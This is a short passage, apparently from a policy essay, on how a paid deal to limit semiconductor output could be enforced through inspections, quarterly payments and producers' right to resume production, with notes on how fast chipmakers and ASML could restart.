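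The producing countries could also take the money and then allow hidden output. Sponsors could protect themselves by paying quarterly, after each inspection. The producers could keep the right to raise output if a payment did not arrive. Chipmakers could use that right fairly soon if they had kept spare lines ready. ASML would need longer, because its customers would need time to order machines again and its suppliers might have laid off the people who make the parts. The Dutch would therefore have good reason to ask for more of their money in advance.
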